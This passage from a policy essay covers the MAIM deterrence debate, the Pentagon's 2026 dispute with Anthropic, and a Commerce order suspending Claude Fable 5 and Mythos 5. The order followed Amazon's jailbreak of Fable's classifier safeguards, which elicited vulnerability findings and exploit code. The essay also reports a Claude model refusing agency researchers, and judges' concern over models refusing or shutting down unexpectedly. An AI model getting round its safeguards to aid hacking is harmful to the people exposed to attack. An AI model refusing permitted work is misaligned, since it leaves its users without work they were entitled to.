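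This answers the complaint that MAIM fails the tests of MAD, but it also removes the best evidence for MAIM, since the long absence of nuclear war does not show that states can live safely with a standing threat of pre-emptive sabotage. Iran is a poor substitute because, unlike the United States and China, it had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack.

States can count missiles and see launches, but progress in AI happens inside a company's computers. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. According to Abecassis of MIRI, developers often cannot predict what their own next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service knows less than they do. He also says the plan is circular, because the threat of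 sabotage is supposed to secure inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that security at most AI laboratories is so lax that capable states can already see what happens inside. They add that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. But a government that has promised sabotage must decide whether its rival's progress calls for it, so uncertainty about that progress is harder for it to tolerate than for a government with no such policy.

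MAIM is also fragile because it relies on lax security, which almost everyone else wants to end. Aschenbrenner and Gladstone AI both called for much tighter protection of American laboratories. Delaney concludes that a supporter of MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, since it would keep rivals from monitoring a project and leave them with only physical attacks. Yet a laboratory open to Chinese spies is also easier for criminals and terrorists to rob, and *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, calls for keeping dangerous AI away from them.

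Nuclear deterrence also has a clear red line, since everyone would recognise a nuclear attack. The nearest equivalent in MAIM is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. In what Abecassis calls salami slicing, a government could give AI a little more of the work each month, so that no single step seemed worth a war. He also doubts that states could draw the line earlier, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too.

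Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact lines. Their example is that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. The example is weaker than it seems, because a national blackout would be obvious to both sides, whereas two governments could honestly disagree about whether a recursion had begun even after seeing the same evidence.

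Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a state can use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. In their critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney had raised the difficulty of knowing who was behind an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say this does not matter, since the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace it. That reply is hard to reconcile with their claim about warnings. If a training run fails and nobody knows why, the rival won't recognize the failure as a warning from Beijing or Washington, and it might mistake an ordinary fault for one.

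MAIM also depends on the speed of AI progress. Abecassis warns that a recursion might produce a decisive advantage before anyone can respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months or years. Delaney points out that MAIM needs progress at a moderate pace, because rivals will not notice in time if it is too fast, and the leader may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking if it is too slow. Mazarr expects slow and uneven progress, with superintelligence arriving in some fields long before others. If he is right, there may be no single moment that justifies an attack.

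### Whether sabotage stops a project or delays it

Deterrence theorists distinguish between denial, which makes an action likely to fail, and punishment, which threatens harm in response even if the action succeeds. MAIM begins as denial. Abecassis considers denial more stable, but only if it almost guarantees failure, and he doubts that sabotage could. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but never halted it. The sample is small, and the players were not facing a real war, but the result fits the low cost of covert sabotage in the model.

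If sabotage only delays a project, the attacker has to keep repeating it. Five attacks that each carry a 5% chance of war carry a combined risk of about 23%, if the risks are independent. The attacker could instead threaten targets outside the AI project, but that shifts the strategy from denial to punishment and makes a wider war more likely.

The two sides disagree about how many targets an attacker would have to hit. Mazarr and his colleagues think a campaign would involve hundreds of sites, which neither country could destroy in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja picture a few enormous data centres, too large and hot to hide underground easily, supplied by equally exposed chip factories. Their picture is closer to how the largest models are trained now. But copies of a finished model can run in many smaller places, and those copies would do the research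 in a recursion. An attack would therefore have to come early, when the evidence to justify it was weakest.

Better algorithms and hardware also drive AI progress, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that MAIM could stop those advances. It adds that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, a dangerously unstable situation.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even if sabotage did not stop every project, a determined rival would have to devote money and effort to protection, which would leave less for research. They add that if the rival kept hardening its data centres and refusing to negotiate, other states would at least know its intentions. The first point is sound, since even a modest delay could give the two governments time to talk. The second is risky, because a country might harden its data centres only in response to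 threats of attack, and the states that made those threats would then take its caution as proof of hostility.

RAND analysts would encourage the hardening. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each hides, disperses and defends its own. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour making the AI industry more resilient, combined with defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces, so that the United States could survive the transition to AGI however it went.

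RAND's analysts would therefore see the same bunker as stabilising, while Hendrycks and Khoja would see it as a provocation. Who is right depends mostly on what the bunker protects. If advanced AI spreads gradually, protecting a project removes rivals' temptation to strike first, as protecting a missile does. But if one project could soon disarm every other country, protecting it removes their last chance to prevent that. Resilience is the better policy unless this stronger prediction is true, and the doubts about finding every submarine apply to it too.

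Abecassis rejects both approaches. He would keep deterrence but draw the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Inspectors could monitor these far more easily than a model's abilities. But governments would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, and China and the United States both want to lead in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar proposal in 2023, for an international agreement to halt frontier AI, enforced as a last resort by airstrikes on data centres that broke it.

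### No sign of an official doctrine

There is no good evidence that any government has adopted MAIM. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay on the idea for general readers, urged the United States to clarify its position on destabilising foreign projects. Mazarr judged that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in terms of MAIM. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead, while Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model.

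There is also no clear record of a government formally rejecting MAIM. A government could have secret plans to sabotage foreign AI, and intelligence agencies would probably prepare some routinely. But a plan can deter rivals only if they know about it, so a government that adopted MAIM as a deterrent would have had to tell them, at least in private. The closest public measures to MAIM are the American export controls on chips, which slow China's AI development without attacking it.

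The United States also had no settled policy for deterring attacks on American AI. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026 by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. The experts placed a national AI deterrence strategy among the ten most important priorities. Gekker and colleagues called the lack of one a significant gap and wrote that no office was responsible for extending existing deterrence policies to AI.

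An October 2024 presidential memorandum had already made it official policy to protect American AI from foreign spies, but it did not settle how the government would respond to a country that stole a model or sabotaged a data centre. The agenda calls for a detailed, mostly classified internal plan and a shorter public statement, with responses such as sanctions and diplomatic penalties.

Such a strategy would work against MAIM, which depends on each side leaving its most dangerous projects open to attack. If the United States promised severe retaliation for any sabotage, China would have less reason to attempt it, and American companies would have less reason to fear it. Gekker and colleagues also warn that publicly naming AI systems as strategic assets could reveal how valuable and how vulnerable they are. In the model, that would raise both *p* and *s*, which could make an attack more attractive.

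## The Pentagon's plans for advanced AI and its dispute with Anthropic

While these writers argued over how to deter a rival's superintelligence, the Pentagon was mostly trying to get its personnel to use commercially available AI. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Defense Department (called the Department of War by the administration since September 2025), signed a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026. The department was already arguing with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over one of the strategy's clauses, on the terms that suppliers must accept. By early March, Hegseth had declared Anthropic a risk to national security.

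### A strategy for faster adoption

In *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and wrote that AI would redefine the character of military affairs over the next decade. He described this as a race and, in a passage on designing weapons systems, as an "AI arms race".

He assigned the first work to seven projects, each under a single leader with six months to give a demonstration:

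- three for fighting, including AI agents that help with everything from planning a campaign to striking a target;
- two for intelligence, one of which is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years";
- two for the department as a whole, including GenAI.mil, a platform that would give three million soldiers and civilians access to leading commercial models.

Hegseth also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles. Military exercises that made no serious use of AI would have their funding reviewed.

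The public text never mentions AGI or superintelligence, but there is also a classified annex, so nobody outside the government can be sure that the department has no plans for either. Still, the public part fits poorly with a belief that AI will give one side a decisive strategic advantage. Hegseth expected a race "for the foreseeable future", in which the side that adopts each new tool faster stays ahead. In the dominance argument, the race ends when somebody wins it. He also planned to rely on publicly released models. A government that expected one model to decide the balance of power would want it before release and would try to keep everybody else from getting it.

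Hegseth told his commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may have meant the alignment of AI systems with their makers' goals, as in the debate about AI risk, but because the memorandum is about bureaucratic delay, he could also have meant agreement between offices.

The strategy thus puts adoption ahead of breakthroughs, as RAND's Jim Mitre did in his 2025 testimony.

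### The committee on AGI

Congress wanted the Pentagon to plan further ahead for AI. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which would have required the defence secretary to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" by 1 April 2026. That December negotiators from both chambers included a similar committee of senior officials in the annual defence authorisation act, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). They named it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, but its remit still covered AGI.

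The members must write policy for governing and adopting advanced AI and for reducing its risks. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI legislation, notes that this covers systems approaching AGI. The members must also judge where AI is heading and what adversaries are doing with it. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in the same organisation's database, Congress kept the deadline of 1 April 2026, required quarterly meetings and asked for a report by 31 January 2027.

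The statute alone cannot show whether the committee has met. If the department kept to the timetable, the committee had met at least twice by December 2026, and its report was not yet due.

Congress has thus assigned people senior enough to act on their findings to track progress in AI, a task like the one JASON proposed in 2017. The committee is one of nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, many of them meant to speed up adoption, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI. They rank it among the most notable, along with a standard method for assessing the AI models that the department already uses.

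### Money and staff

The Pentagon's spending plans also suggest a focus on weapons that exist or nearly exist. In 2026 it asked Congress to raise the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on drones and other autonomous systems, from $225 million to about $55 billion. The new figure is more than 240 times the old one and about 170 times the first sum announced for the Genesis Mission. Congress could refuse the request, and even with the money, the group could not immediately get all the engineers, factories and test ranges it would need.

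The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon had filled only three of ten posts for responsible AI and had not completed 29 of 64 planned efforts. Some of these gaps may be deliberate, since Hegseth had ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with his strategy. Either way, few people are responsible for checking whether a new model is ready, and the strategy allows about a month to put one into service.

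### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, Anthropic began supplying them with separate models, called Claude Gov. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress by Harris and Cho, records that in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic and three other AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each.

The fullest account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Most of the account is based on facts that neither side disputed. Anthropic's policy for military users was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses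 and attacks targets without a person's decision. Those limits were in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause that allowed Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued about them by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from 4 December to 4 March. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

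In his January strategy, Hegseth made the demand a general rule, ordering officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. That gave them until early July, much longer than Anthropic got.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei in person. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

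Lin later treated these two threats as contradictory, since one implies that the company is dangerous and the other that it is essential. Both can be true, because an army that depends on a product it cannot replace has good reason to worry that the supplier might withhold it. But such an army would try to secure the supply or prepare a substitute, and neither aim explains why it would ban contractors from doing private business with the supplier.

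Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" drop the two limits.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments that relied on it up to six months to do so, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the change. About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it, including business unrelated to defence.

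The formal reasons came afterwards, in a four-page risk assessment that Michael finished on 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". By then the Treasury, the health department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and other agencies had begun ending their use of Claude.

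More than a hundred corporate customers asked Anthropic what the ban meant for them. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. In May the Pentagon agreed to use models from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems, but not Anthropic's. In a separate case in June, the Commerce Department briefly put export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models.

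Yet the government kept using Anthropic's work. According to a CNBC report, the military used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of Hegseth's department, was starting to deploy it. These actions are hard to reconcile with a sincere fear that the company would sabotage its products, although officials may have judged that finding software flaws before an enemy did was worth some risk.

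### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the armed forces code, first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: measures suspended | 8 April: suspension refused |
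| Main ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the government, by two votes to one |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation and wider bans struck down | Designation upheld |

Under section 3252, a supply-chain risk is the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic had such access. The company showed that once the military has installed a model, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down, or see what soldiers ask it. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box"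 model.

The remaining issue was trust, and the department distrusted Anthropic mainly because the company had taken the argument to the press. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic, which violates the First Amendment. In her March decision, she had already written that the department "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the March decision a disgrace and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

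When the Washington judges declined to suspend the designation, they traced it to Anthropic's refusal, not to its public statements, according to the order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supplies during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

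In September the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and found that it was. According to law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

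Lin had interpreted both incidents very differently. In one, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had raised a question with a contractor, and Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection. On these facts, her reading is more convincing. But the appeals court had to decide only whether a defence secretary could reasonably hold the fear, not whether it was correct, and judges rarely rule against a defence secretary on that question.

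The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented because she thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent. The majority did not dispute that Anthropic had no such intent.

The combined result is narrower than what Trump and Hegseth announced in February. Contractors may do ordinary business with Anthropic again, and civilian agencies may use Claude, but the Pentagon can exclude the company from its own supply chain. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that a contractor whose product for the Pentagon relies on Claude could be in breach of contract.

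On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). No decision on the petition was public by the start of December, so the designation was still in force.

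### Who should decide

The government's case rests on democratic control of the armed forces. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, and Congress can forbid particular uses, but nobody elected Amodei. If a supplier can decide which lawful operations its product supports, a private company takes over part of the command of the armed forces. In the lawsuit, Michael described a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack can't wait for that call. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a more moderate version of the argument. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks that an essential supplier makes operations uncertain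 when it keeps control over lawful uses.

Anthropic said it limited the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons because it did not believe current models were reliable enough to run them, and such weapons could endanger American troops as well as civilians. It defended its limit on mass surveillance of Americans by arguing that such surveillance violates fundamental rights and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

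Anthropic's limit on weapons reflects its judgement of its own product, and better models could make the limit obsolete. The department could respond by testing the models. But JASON had questioned whether such tests were possible, so Anthropic's caution is understandable. The Pentagon's vacant posts in responsible AI give no reason to think it has solved the problem.

Surveillance is a political question, and here the government has a better claim to decide, because settling such questions is a legislature's job. But a practice can be "lawful" simply because Congress wrote the rules before anyone could easily search and combine millions of people's records, and so did not foresee it. The officials who want to use the software would also be the first to judge whether that use is legal, and a court might not consider the matter for years, if ever. Anthropic's limit was a poor substitute for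 a law restricting such surveillance, but no such law existed.

Even so, a company's right to refuse terms does not entitle it to a contract. Anthropic accepted this, and Lin agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier. The two sides' principles were therefore compatible, since the government could decide how to fight, the company could decide what to sell, and they could part ways if they couldn't agree. Hegseth went further and tried to stop other firms from dealing with Anthropic. This is the weakest part of his case, and the courts have not allowed it.

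In October, 17 former national security officials, including Jake Sullivan and Avril Haines, told the appeals court that even the surviving designation does harm. They said that DOD had reached its conclusion before it had reasons, and that no company can promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they also feared the loss of access to models such as Mythos. The argument that such designations discourage safeguards is plausible, although most of Anthropic's customers are not armies and may want them.

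Michael had not changed his mind by 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, when he told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and the development of weapons. If he was right, Anthropic's limits went well beyond the two in Lin's account. He may have meant the stricter commercial terms, which would matter to the many contractors that use ordinary versions of Claude.

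### What the Pentagon could and could not control

Predictions of transformative AI did not directly cause this dispute. Hegseth wanted unrestricted use of a product he already had, and nothing in the record suggests that he thought it would soon become superintelligent. The predictions mattered more to Anthropic. Its founders built the company around the dangers of advanced AI, and it told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Opponents have since used its warnings against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump cited the company's own statements about the threat from frontier AI when it urged the appeals court to side with the Pentagon. Such warnings give officials a reason to ask why a private firm should control the technology.

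Anthropic had only a contractual promise, which it could neither monitor nor enforce by technical means. Nobody in the case claimed that it could defeat the army, as a company does in the more extreme predictions. Hegseth still described its refusal as a seizure of power, so a government can treat a supplier's refusal as a challenge to its authority long before the supplier has any force of its own.

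He was able to expel Anthropic because other companies were willing to take its place. If one company were far ahead of the rest, expelling it would deprive the military of the best AI available, and the government would have to either accept the company's terms or compel it to serve. The talks about Mythos give some idea of that situation, since officials negotiated when Anthropic had something they badly wanted. A state that wants to keep its freedom of action towards AI companies therefore has a strong interest in competition between them, which a single merged national project would end.

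Changing suppliers also solves only part of the problem. The developer of every frontier model makes choices in training that affect how it behaves, including when it refuses a request, and the Pentagon can't identify those choices by inspecting the finished model. The government argued that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into a model before delivery. Any other developer could do the same for political or commercial reasons, and a contract clause that allows "any lawful use" doesn't protect against this. To remove the risk, the Pentagon would have to train its own models or become much better at testing those it buys.

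The Pentagon also had little financial power over Anthropic. Its contract with the company was worth at most $200 million over two years. In November Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion on the stock exchange, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Harris and Cho report that the dispute also brought the company a surge of new public users. In its early decades the Pentagon was often the main customer for advanced electronics and could set the terms. It is a small customer for frontier AI, so its power over an unwilling company comes mainly from law, and the courts have so far allowed it to use less of that power than it claimed.

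Some AI executives have meanwhile gained influence inside the department. On 30 September Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a study of future military technology, and named among its leaders Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, and the former politician Newt Gingrich. Musk's xAI is one of the companies whose models the Pentagon has allowed on its classified systems. Three watchdog groups sued in November, arguing that the study breaks federal rules on openness and balanced membership. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that a judge has ordered the department to preserve the project's records while the case continues.

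## The US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within five hours, Anthropic had switched both off for all users worldwide. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

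### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying system (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that might help with a cyberattack.

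Anthropic said that it, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said the government knew about the planned release and did not object. Another source close to the company told the Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had approved it.

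On Thursday evening Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to damage the company. Nolan (2026) wrote in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests at the government's request. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

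The government and Anthropic describe Friday differently. A senior official told Politico, in a remark quoted by the privacy association IAPP, that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic's source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without further details, and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models. Anthropic left them running. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

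### How the order worked

Lutnick's letter was private, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it four days later. The legal mechanism has several steps:

1. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce can require a licence to export civilian technology that has military uses. The law covers information as well as physical goods.
2. The department usually publishes a rule that applies to everyone. With an "is informed" letter, it can instead tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).
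3. Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.
4. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. This is called a "deemed export". An engineer in San Francisco who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident is, for this purpose, abroad.
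5. Lutnick demanded a licence before Anthropic gave either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever located. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, adds that he threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Anthropic already blocked access from China, but a user's location does not reveal their nationality. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check millions of users' citizenship in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Business customers made the problem harder because, as Greenberg Traurig points out, a firm's own software may send requests to Claude automatically, which could give foreign employees access even if they never log in to Anthropic's service.

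The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) observed in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that barring them from the models could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The fourth step is the weakest, because it is doubtful that using a model amounts to receiving its technology. A user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had taken a similar view of remote access to cloud software in 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives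 passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS could already control such access.

The government could reply that a rival can copy a model through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But programmers can also reconstruct source code from finished software with enough effort, and the regulations still exclude finished software from the deemed-export rule. Rozenshtein thought the government had at least a plausible case, because an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled information. That would justify controls on dangerous answers, but it is a poor reason to stop foreign nationals from using Fable for harmless tasks such as writing a letter.

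The second power Lutnick used is also a poor fit for the order. It concerns military intelligence in a specified group of countries, but he used it to exclude citizens of every country, including American allies. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded Commerce's authority. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

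### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the government's side on 13 June. He said that a trusted partner had got past the guardrails separating Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos, that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. In a passage Rozenshtein quotes, Sacks said the flaw could give users the "operability of a cyber weapon".

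Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not determine what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter with the company.

On the evening of the order, Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was narrow and exposed only a few minor, already known flaws. In a fuller account at the end of June, it said that Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could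 write the same demonstration code.

If those results are right, the jailbreak gave Chinese intelligence only what it could also get from a Chinese model. The results come from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from them, but they have some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed Anthropic in an open letter on 14 June, though probably few of them had seen the report.

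The risk that the safeguards would fail was a better argument for the order than the flaws themselves. Only safeguards stood between the public and Mythos-level hacking, and Amazon had got past part of them within days of the launch. A more skilled attacker might get further. Anthropic had itself predicted that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But it expected the same of every developer's safeguards, and warned that a rule against any model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

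Anthropic also objected to how the government had acted. The company had received only verbal evidence, and Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to stop an unsafe model, and Amodei had called for that power earlier that month. He wanted its use to be based on outside assessments, with protection against political favouritism.

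### What changed before the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend and met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners included American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June he removed the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July.

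In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing office, examined both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic described no change to the underlying model.

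In his letter withdrawing the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models" and to report malicious activity (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic said it would give officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and provide computing power for government tests. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would be based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

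Officials had used a dispute over a jailbreak to win these promises, which went well beyond repairing one flaw and gave them a say in how Anthropic releases its models.

### Why the government acted

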